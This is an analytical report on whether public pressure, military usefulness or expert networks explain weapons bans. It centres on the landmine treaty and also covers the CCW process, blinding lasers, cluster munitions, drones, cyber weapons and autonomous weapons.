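# Public Indifference and Arms Control for Emerging Weapons

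## What public indifference means and how weapons treaties are made

Arms control refers to agreements between states to limit the development, production, possession or use of particular weapons. During the Cold War it mostly meant bargaining between the United States and the Soviet Union over nuclear arsenals. Another kind developed alongside it in the 1990s, which the political scientist Petrova calls humanitarian arms control in *Humanitarian Arms Control I* (2025). In this kind, governments prohibit a weapon because of what it does to people, especially civilians. The best-known examples are the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Large campaigns by non-governmental organizations preceded both treaties, which has encouraged the belief that weapons get banned because of public concern.

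Other cases don't fit this belief well. In 1995 states banned lasers that blind soldiers, although the public paid little attention to the subject. No treaty restricts autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, even though many polls show majorities against them and an international campaign has opposed them since 2012. Scholars and practitioners offer three rival explanations for such outcomes. One is public pressure. Another is that states give up weapons with little military use and keep the rest, whatever the public thinks. The third is that outcomes depend on the work of a fairly small circle of experts, established organizations and diplomatic forums.

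In this debate, public indifference means low attention and little organized action, which is different from approval. The public can be indifferent to a weapon even if most people say they oppose it when polled.

### Opinion, salience and mobilization

The phrase "public support for a ban" conflates public opinion, salience and mobilization. Public opinion is what people say they favor or oppose when asked, whether or not they care much about it. It has a direction, for or against, and an intensity, which is how firmly a person holds the view. Salience is how much attention an issue gets and how important people consider it compared with other issues. Mobilization is organized public action on the issue, such as campaigning, petitioning, protesting, lobbying or voting. Each needs its own measure, and all the measures have weaknesses.

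| Component | Possible indicator | Weakness of the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Share of a representative sample that opposes the weapon | Includes people who had never thought about it before the interview |
| Intensity | Share that chooses "strongly oppose" | A strong answer costs the respondent nothing |
| Salience | Share that names the issue unprompted as important; volume of news coverage | Few people name any single weapon; news volume reflects editors' choices as well as readers' interest |
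| Mobilization | Member organizations, signatures, letters to legislators, turnout at protests | A click on a petition and a year of volunteer work can each count as one supporter |

The numbers can differ widely for one weapon. In a hypothetical country, 65 percent of adults oppose a weapon, 40 percent strongly, but fewer than one in a hundred mentions it when an interviewer asks about the most important issues of the day. A minister who sees all these figures will conclude that hardly anyone is going to change a vote over the weapon, but would think a ban was a popular cause after seeing only the 65 percent.

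Public indifference leaves a government free either to ignore the majority or to agree to a ban, since neither choice will meet much opposition at home. Indifference alone therefore cannot explain why a treaty is missing. There must also be another factor, such as a defense ministry that wants to keep the weapon.

Mobilization is the most visible of the four components, and it is easy to overrate. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a study by the Canadian peace organization Project Ploughshares, concludes that the Million Faces petition worked. The petition, a collection of photographs that arms trade campaigners delivered to the UN Secretary-General, was the largest photo petition in the world at the time. But the same study traces the Arms Trade Treaty back to a 1978 General Assembly resolution, which was followed by many more resolutions, a proposed code of conduct and a draft convention.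 The petition was one event in this long sequence, and the sequence alone does not show how much the petition contributed.

### What counts as success

Success in arms control also has several meanings. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, apply a behavioral test, under which arms control succeeds when it restrains what states develop, build, deploy or use. A tacit understanding can therefore succeed without a treaty, and a treaty that everyone signs fails if nobody obeys it. They add that few agreements are free of violations and that some hold only for a time. This test is a sensible way to judge whether an agreement did any good, but it is too coarse for finding causes, because a campaign might bring about a treaty without influencing whether armies obey it.

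The simplest measure is whether states agree to a binding treaty. A political declaration does not count, however many governments endorse it. According to *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 90 states have endorsed a 2022 declaration on the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities. Endorsing it gave them no new legal duties.

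Treaties also differ in how much they forbid. In 1996 states tightened an existing agreement on mines to prohibit anti-personnel mines that standard detectors cannot find. Those that soldiers lay by hand or from vehicles must either destroy themselves after a time or lie inside a fenced area under military watch. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer any anti-personnel mine. A study that records both simply as "treaty reached" leaves out most of what campaigners were fighting about.

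According to Petrova, the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 member states as of September 2024, but China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States had not joined. States can follow a treaty's rules without joining it. Petrova reports that the United States kept to the core bans on use, export and transfer for more than two decades, apart from a single mine in Afghanistan, until it decided in November 2024 to send mines to Ukraine. Petrova takes this restraint as a sign of stigmatization, the process by which governments and publics come to regard a weapon as unacceptable whatever its military use. This is plausible but uncertain, since an army with little need for mines would have behaved in much the same way.

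The last measure is durability, which researchers had little reason to use until recently. SIPRI reports that when Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on March 6, 2025, it became the first state to withdraw from a humanitarian arms control treaty. By February 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had all left the Mine Ban Treaty, citing security concerns related to Russia's war in Ukraine.

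Some disagreements about public attention look smaller when the measures are considered separately. Scharre and Lamberth cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who lists advocacy and public opinion as one of eight factors that influence whether a weapons ban succeeds, but calls it "far from decisive." Her judgment could be correct about whether a major military power gives up a weapon it values but wrong about whether a hundred other governments write a treaty.

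### Two routes to a treaty

The standing forum for such questions is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 and which entered into force in 1983. It has 128 parties. The main text is procedural, and almost all the rules about weapons are in separate protocols, at least two of which a state must accept when it joins. According to the edition of the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), the 1980 protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect (Protocol I), mines and booby-traps (II) and incendiary weapons (III). Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, followed in 1995, and the stricter version of Protocol II in May 1996.

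Protocol V, adopted on November 28, 2003, covers explosive remnants of war, the unexploded or abandoned munitions that fighting leaves behind. According to the UN disarmament office's page *CCW Protocol V on Explosive Remnants of War*, parties must mark and clear these remnants in territory they control once hostilities end, and must as far as possible keep records of the explosives they used. The protocol does not ban any weapons. Blinding lasers are the only new category of weapon that the CCW's members have agreed to prohibit since 1980.

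Any party may propose a further protocol. If a majority of at least eighteen parties agrees, the UN Secretary-General convenes a conference open to all states. The periodic review conferences can also consider proposals. A Group of Governmental Experts, made up of national delegations, usually works on the text beforehand, as it did for Protocol V in 2002 and 2003. A protocol takes effect six months after twenty states accept it, and it binds only states that accept it.

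Adoption is the obstacle because CCW members decide by consensus. *The meaning of consensus in the context of multilateral disarmament* (2026), an essay on a disarmament blog, defines consensus as the absence of a formal objection. This is a weaker requirement than unanimity, since a government can let a text pass while recording its reservations. But any one state can still block a decision, including one about procedure. In November 2024, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual CCW meeting only if the other members restricted observers' participation. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that the members ended up holding the meeting in informal mode.

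Yet consensus at the CCW is a custom more than a fixed rule. The convention requires only that states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention," which they had adopted without a vote. According to *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a paper from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, UN lawyers advised in 1995 that this precedent did not bind later conferences, which could choose a voting procedure. The paper proposes a two-thirds majority as a fallback.

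Members have still kept to consensus, probably for different reasons on each side. Opponents of a protocol can avoid being bound by it by not joining, but a veto also lets them stop other states from adopting it and presenting it as the standard for everyone. Supporters of new rules want states with large militaries to take part, and an outvoted power might leave. The convention's preamble expresses the wish that all states join, "especially the militarily significant States."

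The other route is a separate conference of willing states. A champion state leads and hosts the effort, inviting governments that already favor a ban, and the participants set their own rules. Canada did this for landmines after the CCW had failed to agree on a full prohibition, and Norway did it for cluster munitions. Both processes aimed for consensus but allowed a majority vote if that failed, so no single government could block the text. Both produced total bans, but the United States, Russia and China did not join them.

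This was less new than it seemed in the 1990s. Petrova notes that states made most humanitarian treaties by majority decision before the Second World War, and that provisions some great powers refused to ratify became customary law over time and bound those powers too. Campaigners on autonomous weapons have this precedent in mind. *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings, argues that states have used consensus as a veto for years and should move the subject to a more democratic forum.

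### The weapons and their legal status in December 2026

Anti-personnel landmines explode when a person steps on, touches or comes close to them, and they can remain active for decades after a war. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits them only for its members. Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Many bomblets fail to explode and then lie in the ground like mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions prohibits cluster munitions, also only for its members.

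CCW Protocol IV prohibits the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons, which are lasers designed specifically to cause permanent blindness. Project Ploughshares describes the protocol as a major exception among weapons bans because states agreed on it before anyone had used the weapons in war.

Armed drones are uncrewed aircraft that carry missiles or bombs, typically with a remote operator who flies the aircraft and decides when to fire. No treaty specifically bans or restricts them, and the general laws of war apply to their use as they do to piloted aircraft. Cyber weapons are programs or intrusions that damage or disable computer systems and whatever depends on them. No treaty deals specifically with them either. One difficulty, according to Project Ploughshares, is that weapons are hard to define in cyberspace, where the tools are intangible and the same technology has many civilian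 uses.

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says autonomous weapons are already a reality. The opportunity in the title, the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Members instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

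During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more loosely, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" one. Either way, the count records the positions of governments and does not show how many citizens of those countries have heard of the subject.

### The limits of comparing six weapons

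Six weapons are a small sample for testing three explanations, and they differ in almost every respect that might matter. The landmine ban, for example, had a large campaign behind it. Its advocates could argue that mines had limited military value, and aid organizations had collected evidence in the field. The Cold War had also just ended, which gave smaller states more room to act without the great powers. All three explanations fit the treaty, so it cannot be used to choose among them.

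The case of blinding lasers is more informative. If states banned them without much public attention, then bans do not always require it. But the case does not show whether low military value or expert work made the difference, or whether public attention might be necessary to ban a weapon that armies want more.

The cases are also not independent. Petrova describes the landmine process as the model for the one on cluster munitions, so the two treaties are weaker evidence for the method than two separate successes would be.

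Much of the literature also has a selection problem, because it examines campaigns that ended in a treaty. Project Ploughshares, for example, finds it significant that weaker agreements preceded all six of the treaties it features, and concludes that progress can be incremental. But a sample of finished treaties leaves out the weak agreements that led nowhere, so it can't show how often a weak agreement grows into a strong one. Scharre and Lamberth partly avoid this problem by including failures, such as the attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, but they still cover only weapons that somebody tried to control. Where nobody tried, there is usually no conference record to study, and indifference may have mattered most in those cases.

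Many writers on the subject have taken part in the campaigns they describe, or work for organizations that did. They know the negotiations well and have some reason to think that campaigning works.

Comparing different weapons can refute a sweeping claim, such as that no ban happens without public outcry, but it is much worse at measuring how much difference public attention makes. The better evidence for that comes from the details of each case, especially whether a government changed its position before or after the campaign reached its voters, and whether its armed forces had already lost interest in the weapon by then.

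## The view that public pressure produces treaties, and the landmine ban

The landmine ban is the usual example of a treaty that public pressure produced. The simplest version of this view is that governments give up a weapon once enough people learn what it does and demand a change. Political scientists have developed a more careful version, in which organized groups are mainly responsible for the treaty and many of the governments that join never face pressure at home.

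### How a new norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the process into three stages. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity, in this case states. In the first stage, emergence, people with strong ideas about proper conduct, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade a few governments. Norm entrepreneurs need an organization to work from and must describe the problem in terms their audience already accepts.

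The second stage is the norm cascade, when governments adopt the norm largely because others have. They want other states to regard them as legitimate members of the group, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. The last stage is internalization, when people stop debating the norm and follow it as a matter of course. Many norms fail in the first stage.

Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that the tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Their main evidence is women's suffrage. Twenty states, about a third of those then in existence, had accepted it by 1930, more than eighty years after the first American women's rights convention. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Before 1930, countries gave women the vote only under strong pressure from their own suffrage organizations, but afterward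 countries did so without such pressure.

Which states adopt the norm also matters. A landmine ban needed to include some countries that made or used mines, since a promise from a country that did neither would change little. Countries with moral standing could also lead others to join, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela.

This theory makes a narrower claim about the public than campaigners sometimes do. It predicts that the first states to adopt a ban do so under domestic pressure and that the rest imitate them. A late signatory whose citizens had barely heard of landmines would be consistent with it, but an early adopter with no campaign at home would count against it.

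Two other studies focus on what non-governmental organizations (NGOs) did to start the process. *Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price 1998) concludes that NGOs made landmines illegitimate by taking some of the authority over the question away from states. *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique* (Petrova 2018) argues that on landmines, and later on cluster munitions, NGOs took decisions about the use of force out of a closed circle of commanders and arms control diplomats and opened them to public debate. Immanent critique means judging a practice by the standards its defenders profess. Armies already accepted that they must spare civilians where they can, so NGOs only had to compare that rule with what mines did, without opposing war as such. According to *Arms control and disarmament diplomacy* (Johnson 2013), this focus on human harm shifted the burden of justification to the governments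 that wanted to keep the weapon.

Together, these accounts describe a chain of events. Doctors and aid workers gather evidence about victims, and campaigners turn it into a simple message that journalists can use. News coverage then embarrasses governments that defend the weapon. A few governments ban it on their own, one of them offers to host negotiations, and others join to avoid being left out.

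### From an ordinary weapon to a public cause

Armies had used landmines since the Crimean War and the American Civil War, mainly to protect positions and to steer enemy troops into the line of fire. As late as 1994, all states agreed that mines were legal, according to *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford 2000). Few people outside the armed forces had thought about it. By the early 1980s, only one American military manual discussed mines in relation to humanitarian law. Fifteen years after states adopted the CCW, with its protocol on mines, only 52 had ratified it. In the 1980s, the Soviet army in Afghanistan and the warring parties in Cambodia laid mines in very large numbers, and other governments did nothing to restrict them.

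The first demands for a ban came from organizations that worked with the victims. In January 1991 the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children called for one in testimony to the US Senate about injured people in Cambodian refugee camps. Later that year the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the German medical aid organization Medico International decided to build an international coalition. Six organizations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. By June 1997 the ICBL had more than 1,000 member organizations in 54 countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*.

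These groups had evidence that defense ministries lacked. A study of ICRC hospitals found that surgeons needed 103.2 units of blood for every 100 mine injuries, compared with 44.9 for every 100 wounded patients overall. A 1991 study of Cambodia counted more than 30,000 amputees in a population of 8.5 million. Campaigners also used a global estimate that mines killed or maimed 26,000 people a year, about 80 percent of them civilians.

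The campaign's message was easy to understand. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Keck and Sikkink's finding that norms spread well across cultures when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and when the link between cause and injury is short. A ban on mines meets both conditions, since a child who steps on a mine can lose a leg. Petrova recalls mines being described as "weapons of mass destruction in slow motion" that killed someone every twenty minutes. The campaign's estimate of 26,000 casualties a year does come to one person every twenty minutes, but it includes the injured as well as the dead.

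Other numbers were much further off. Rutherford, who is sympathetic to the campaign and testified at a Senate hearing on mines in 1994, reports that many of its statistics were inflated. An early estimate of 35 million mines in Afghanistan later became a round 10 million. Even the lower figure would have required Soviet forces to lay 3,000 mines a day for nine years. A Red Cross deminer calculated that the estimate for Angola implied four jumbo jets full of mines arriving every day for twenty years. In Kuwait, analysts first assumed Iraq had laid 9 million mines, but a later survey found about 1.7 million. Hardly anyone seriously challenged such figures until the months before the treaty was ready to sign, when the subject already had governments' attention. The hospital data show that the suffering was real, but part of the campaign's publicity came from numbers that nobody had checked.

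Campaigners were more careful about the military argument. The ICBL did not deny that mines were useful in some situations, but argued that they harmed civilians out of proportion to their limited military benefit. The laws of war already prohibit such disproportionate harm. The ICBL also argued that mines are indiscriminate, because the victim sets them off. Robert Sherman of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that no shell or bomb can tell a child from a soldier either. But he conceded one difference, which is that mines go on injuring civilians long after a war is over.

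### From Geneva to Ottawa

The CCW's members reviewed their rules on mines between September 1995 and May 1996 and agreed on a stricter version of Protocol II, which still allowed armies to use most anti-personnel mines. Russia, India, China and the United States said they needed mines to protect borders, and because the CCW decides by consensus, their opposition ruled out a ban. In July 1996, Jaksic (1996), a campaign supporter, summed up the results in the subtitle of *Anti-landmines Campaign*, "Not Much Success So Far!"

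The meetings helped the campaign in one way, by producing a group of like-minded states that could meet separately. The ICBL circulated a list of "good guys," the governments that favored a total ban, and gave it to journalists. Belgium had passed the first national ban in March 1995. Canada followed in January 1996 with a moratorium on producing, trading and using anti-personnel mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Commonwealth Countries Supporting the Ban Treaty*.

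Canada invited governments to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996. At the end, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to have a treaty ready for signature by December 1997. Inter Press Service reported that Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch argued at the time that this deadline and the growing number of supporters were a crucial boost for the campaign. Before then, governments had argued over whether to ban all mines or only the cheap ones that do not deactivate themselves.

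The United States preferred the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum that works by consensus, and proposed a global ban there in January 1997. Diplomats expected the forum to stall over a nuclear disarmament dispute, according to The Independent's *Britain backs US plan for global ban on landmines*. Mexico then kept mines off the agenda. Meanwhile, the states in the Ottawa process worked on a text at meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. Representatives of 153 governments came to Brussels in June 1997, and by then nearly a hundred governments had pledged to finish the treaty that year.

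American negotiators joined the talks for the final conference, which opened in Oslo in September. They asked to keep mines in Korea and to redefine anti-personnel mines so that the ban would exempt those that US forces scatter together with anti-tank mines. They also wanted a delay before the ban took effect, which *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban* (Garamone, 1997) puts at nine years. The Oslo rules allowed a vote, so the other delegations could refuse the American terms and continue. President Clinton announced on September 17 that the United States would not sign, and delegates from about 100 countries adopted the text the next day. More than 120 states signed it in Ottawa in December, and it entered into force on March 1, 1999.

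Finnemore and Sikkink see their tipping point in these events. About 60 states, close to a third of the total, supported a ban by May 1997, and the number doubled by December. They write that 124 states ratified the treaty that month, but these states only signed it then, and all but a few ratified it later. Signing is a much smaller step for a government than ratifying, so the error makes the cascade look more dramatic than it was.

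Axworthy's deadline for signature may explain the same numbers more simply. Governments often put off decisions until the last moment, so a rush of signatures in late 1997 would have been likely even if the sixtieth supporter had no special influence on the rest. France and Britain, both mine producers, also changed sides in the middle of that year, and their influence is hard to separate from that of the total number of supporters. The one-third threshold describes two past cases well without explaining them, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and cannot predict when they will.

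### What the public thought about mines

The evidence on public opinion in these years is thin. Rutherford relies on one international poll, which he dates to spring 1996. Gallup International asked people in 21 countries whether they personally favored their country "signing the landmine ban treaty," and majorities in every country did. No such treaty existed until the following year, so either the date is wrong or the respondents were judging the idea of a treaty.

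| Country | In favor of signing | Signed in December 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 92% | Yes |
| Spain | 91% | Yes |
| Russia | 83% | No |
| India | 82% | No |
| United States | 60% | No |
| Japan | 58% | Yes |

Rutherford reports only these six results, which include the two highest and the two lowest. Japan signed despite having the weakest public support of all 21 countries. Russia and India stayed out although more than four in five people there wanted to join. Russia's government may have had little reason to fear its voters on this question, but India was an established democracy. A majority in a poll was not enough to bring a country into the treaty.

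The poll measured which side people took, but not how much the issue mattered to them. News coverage would give some indication of that, but the available measures of coverage are no better than the poll. Rutherford quotes a study by Price and Hope in the 1999 edition of *Landmine Monitor*, the campaign's own yearbook, which found that the media rarely reported mine incidents before the campaign became prominent and increasingly treated them as news afterward. Rutherford gives no figures for the increase. The finding supports the claim that campaigners created the attention rather than merely benefiting from it. It cannot show whether governments reacted to the coverage, because officials were also meeting the campaigners in person during those years.

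### Why individual governments changed their position

Accounts of particular governments are more informative than the polls. The best evidence that public attention mattered comes from Britain. In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, visited minefields in Angola as a guest of the British Red Cross and called for a ban. Her call contradicted government policy, and one official called her a "loose cannon." The Independent reported that the government, "perhaps sensing public support" for her remarks, quickly distanced itself from the criticism and emphasized that it wanted to ban most anti-personnel mines.

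The larger change came after the Labour Party won the May election with a landmine ban in its program. Labour at first kept a right to use mines in exceptional circumstances but later dropped it. Rutherford credits Diana and the British NGOs with building public support and making the new government keep its promise. This is plausible, but the change of government would probably have moved British policy somewhat without her. Giving up mines was also a fairly small sacrifice for Britain, which, according to the previous government, had not manufactured them for years. Diana died on August 31, a day before the Oslo conference began. Britain had already changed sides by then, so public grief over her death cannot explain its decision, though it must have drawn more attention to Oslo.

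The Canadian government did much to create the public pressure on itself. A Liberal government elected in 1993 began to consult NGOs on foreign policy. It and Mines Action Canada, the national coalition, agreed on little at their first meetings. The coalition set up a toll-free telephone line, organized letters to officials and recruited the singer Bruce Cockburn. In 1995 and 1996 the government included coalition representatives in its delegation to the CCW negotiations. Rutherford writes that Axworthy needed these groups to mobilize public opinion behind the policy he wanted. Axworthy told NGOs at the Ottawa conference that they were "largely responsible for our being here today." Public support made it easier for the minister to do what he already favored.

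Personal connections were important in South Africa, which banned mines in February 1997. More than 100 organizations had joined the national campaign, and many of their members knew people in Mandela's government from the struggle against apartheid. The defense minister, Joe Modise, also told Rutherford that Norman Schwarzkopf had influenced the decision. Schwarzkopf, the American general who had commanded the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, was one of fifteen retired officers who endorsed a ban in a full-page letter in the *New York Times* in April 1996.

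The United States acted against landmines early but later refused the demands of the full public campaign. Senator Patrick Leahy took up the issue after meeting children in Central America whom mines had disabled. At the urging of the Vietnam veterans' foundation and other NGOs, the Senate voted in 1992 to suspend mine exports, and in 1993 it extended the suspension by 100 votes to none. The ICBL only started in October 1992, so a mass campaign cannot explain the first vote. In September 1997, according to an RFE/RL press review, the *Philadelphia Inquirer* described Clinton as resisting a worldwide campaign that used images of children. The defense secretary, William Cohen, complained in print that news coverage made his country look responsible for the tragedy. The publicity embarrassed the administration enough to draw a response but did not change its decision to refuse.

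In Canada, South Africa and the early American debate, then, organized groups directly lobbied politicians who were willing to listen. This kind of mobilization needs a few hundred committed people but does not require voters to consider the issue important. *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause, 2014) reviews campaigns from landmines to nuclear weapons and lists the key ingredients as policy uncertainty, the chance to reframe an issue, significant resources and strategic partnerships. Broad public concern is not on the list, although it might help a campaign gain some of these.

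### The end of the Cold War and the value of mines

The campaign also had good timing. During the Cold War, aid organizations could not reach many mined areas, and governments paid more attention to nuclear weapons. By the mid-1990s both conditions had changed. A Canadian diplomat who helped run the treaty process said that negotiators had no other international arms control work to distract them. Smaller allies of the great powers could also set their own policies at less risk. Nearly all NATO members signed, as did most of the Soviet Union's former allies in Eastern Europe.

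Rutherford replies that the end of the Cold War does not explain why governments took up landmines rather than child soldiers or environmental damage, which had equally good claims on their attention. This is a good point, and it suggests that the end of the Cold War made some humanitarian treaty more likely, while the campaign helped determine that it would be about mines. Nobody can say whether the same campaign would have succeeded in 1982, during the Cold War.

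Doubts about the military value of mines are a stronger challenge to the public pressure view. In March 1996 the ICRC published *Anti-personnel Landmines*, a study of how mines had performed in past wars. The main text was by Blagden, a retired British brigadier with a background in combat engineering who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance. The study concluded that the humanitarian consequences of mines far outweighed their military benefit, and a meeting of senior military experts unanimously agreed. Blagden was not neutral, since he was also the source of an estimate of 200 million mines worldwide. But his conclusions gave politicians an answer to their own generals, as did the letter from the retired American officers.

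Security interests could also explain which states joined. Rutherford found that 71 percent of states in the Middle East opposed the treaty, compared with less than 7 percent in the Americas, where governments had fewer enemies. Poland and four other members have since left over the threat from Russia. A skeptic can conclude that the campaign persuaded states to give up a weapon they hardly needed.

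Petrova (2018) rejects the claim that only militarily useless weapons ever get banned. Rutherford argues more narrowly that security interests may explain which states signed, but not why a treaty existed. Mines had not suddenly become useless in 1992. If low military value were enough to produce a ban, governments could have banned mines earlier, but they did not try until NGOs raised the subject. This seems right, but it leaves the campaign with a smaller role. The campaign brought about negotiations and an unusually complete ban, but the number of states willing to join still depended heavily on how much they thought they needed mines.

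### States outside the treaty

The United States, Russia and China, which all had large arsenals, did not join the treaty, and this limits how much success the campaign can claim. Petrova, in an article on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, argues that their opposition may even have helped, because new norms can gain support in reaction to great-power resistance. Press coverage in 1997 gives this some support, since ICBL leaders believed that journalists liked the story of small organizations and middle-sized countries taking on the major military powers. But even if the three countries' opposition won the treaty more signatures, they remain outside it.

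Defenders of the treaty answer that it has influenced non-members anyway. Bower (2015), in *Norms without the great powers*, argues that a multilateral treaty creates social expectations that reach states outside it. He finds widespread changes in behavior among both members of the Mine Ban Treaty and non-members, including the United States. Finnemore and Sikkink noticed an early sign of this. American officials kept explaining why they needed mines in Korea, which would have been unnecessary if nobody had thought using mines was wrong. When Clinton refused to sign, he also promised to increase spending on mine clearance by about 25 percent from a planned $68 million, and appointed a retired general who had spoken out for a ban to advise him on the issue.

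Later American restraint in using and exporting mines is consistent with Bower's argument. It lasted until 2024, with one known exception. But the treaty cannot have started this restraint, because the Senate had suspended exports five years before the treaty existed. Russia faced the same international expectations, yet it used mines in Chechnya and Georgia within two years of the signing. The difference suggests that outside pressure works best on a government that also has critics in its own legislature and among its veterans.

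## The view that military usefulness decides which weapons are restricted

Skeptics argue that most members of the landmine ban gave up a weapon they hardly needed. This fits a more general theory that states rarely give up effective weapons and that campaigns succeed mainly against weapons of doubtful value. If this theory is correct, public indifference explains little, because states would keep the weapons their armies value and ban those they don't, whether or not the public was alarmed.

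*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) gives a detailed version of the theory. Watts, a law professor and US Army Reserve lawyer, reviewed attempts to restrict weapons from poison to nuclear arms. The laws of war condemn weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, or that depend on treachery. He considers these principles the best predictors of a ban, but governments disagree about what they mean. He therefore adds six attributes of weapons that make restriction easier or harder.

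### Watts's six attributes

The most important attribute may be effectiveness. Watts calls a weapon effective if it can reach enemies that other weapons cannot, or decide a battle or a war. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia, which had joined the first declaration, did not ratify the renewal. The renewed ban is technically still in force, but it did nothing significant to limit bombing in later wars. Incendiary weapons are also effective, since burning fuel can reach soldiers inside bunkers. Despite intense campaigns against them, the CCW's 1980 protocol only limits their use near concentrations of civilians, so armies may still use them against enemy soldiers.

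The evidence on whether novelty leads to restriction is mixed. Watts adopts the writer Robert O'Connell's idea that officers readily accept weapons with familiar predecessors, as the missile has in the catapult, and distrust those without any. States agreed early on to limit gas and aerial bombing, but repeated attempts to ban submarines, which were also new, failed. Watts finds that governments now mostly prefer to wait and see.

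Deployment is how widely armies already have the weapon. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them, and prohibited biological weapons in 1925, when few armies were thought to have them in useful numbers. Once a weapon is in service, governments will sometimes accept rules on its use, but they resist a total ban for a long time.

Watts uses "medical compatibility" to mean that military doctors can treat the wounds with their usual methods. Weapons that cause such wounds tend to escape regulation. Glass fragments do not appear on X-rays, so surgeons have to search the body for them, and states readily agreed to ban weapons that injure mainly by such fragments. The example does not isolate the medical factor because, as Watts also notes, armies had never widely deployed these weapons and gained no special advantage from them.

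The people or states that dominate warfare try to ban disruptive weapons that threaten their position, but they nearly always fail. By the eleventh century, a crossbow bolt could pierce the best armor, so a commoner with little training could kill a knight. According to the usual account, the Second Lateran Council of the Catholic Church forbade the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139. Watts mentions another reading, in which the council was condemning bets on archery at tournaments. If the council did ban crossbows, the ban failed, because by the end of the twelfth century they were the dominant hand-held missile weapon in most of western Europe.

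The last attribute, notoriety, is the only one that directly concerns the public. Watts writes that voters rarely decide what weapons their countries own, but that public opinion has influenced revisions of the law. His account of submarines shows how little public opinion can achieve against a valuable weapon. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the American delegation received 400,000 letters and telegrams in favor of restraints on submarines and 4,000 against. The conference drafted a rule that a submarine must bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. France refused to ratify the treaty, which never took effect. States adopted similar rules in 1930 and 1936, but no major naval power obeyed them in the Second World War. However, the letter writers were presumably Americans, so they could not vote in France, and their own delegate had proposed the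 rule.

### The attributes applied to six weapons

In the table below, "for" means that an attribute favors restricting the weapon, and "against" means that it makes restriction harder. Watts gives no scores, so the ratings without an asterisk summarize his remarks. The exceptions are those for autonomous weapons, which summarize remarks in *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* by Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy (2021), who taught law at the US Military Academy. An asterisk marks this report's own rating, which applies Watts's definitions to a weapon he does not assess when he sets out that attribute.

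| Weapon | Effectiveness | Novelty | Deployment | Medical compatibility | Disruptiveness | Notoriety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Against | Against* | Against | Against | For* | For |
| Blinding lasers | For* | Against | For | For* | For* | Against* |
| Cluster munitions | Against* | Against* | Against | Against | For* | For |
| Armed drones | Against* | Against* | Against* | Against* | Against* | Unclear* |
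| Cyber weapons | Unclear* | Unclear* | Against* | Does not apply* | Against* | Against* |
| Autonomous weapons | Against | Unclear | Unclear | Against | For | For |

Several of these ratings are open to dispute. Watts treats mine injuries as physical trauma that surgeons know how to handle, although treating them takes more than twice as much blood as the average war wound. He lists blinding lasers among the new weapons that states at first declined to regulate, but their newness counts in favor of a ban under deployment. He claims only that disruptive weapons are hard to restrict, which does not imply that other weapons are easy to restrict, so the three asterisked "for" ratings on disruptiveness are generous.

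The disruptiveness rating for autonomous weapons is more questionable. Reeves and colleagues count disruptiveness in favor of regulation, because strong states might agree to limit sales and transfers to keep the weapons from smaller countries and armed groups. The worry has some basis, since they cite a report that the Islamic State used modified commercial drones to carry out between 60 and more than 100 bombings a month in Iraq and Syria in 2017. But Watts argued that states often attempt such restrictions and rarely succeed, so by his definition the rating should be "against."

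It is unclear whether autonomous weapons count as deployed, because the term covers so many systems. Reeves and colleagues note that at least 30 countries already had weapons that select their own targets, mostly defensive ones under human supervision, while offensive systems were still in development. They add that Watts's examples each involve a single weapon and mainly concern attempts at total bans, whereas for autonomous weapons states are more likely to agree on a set of rules than on a total ban.

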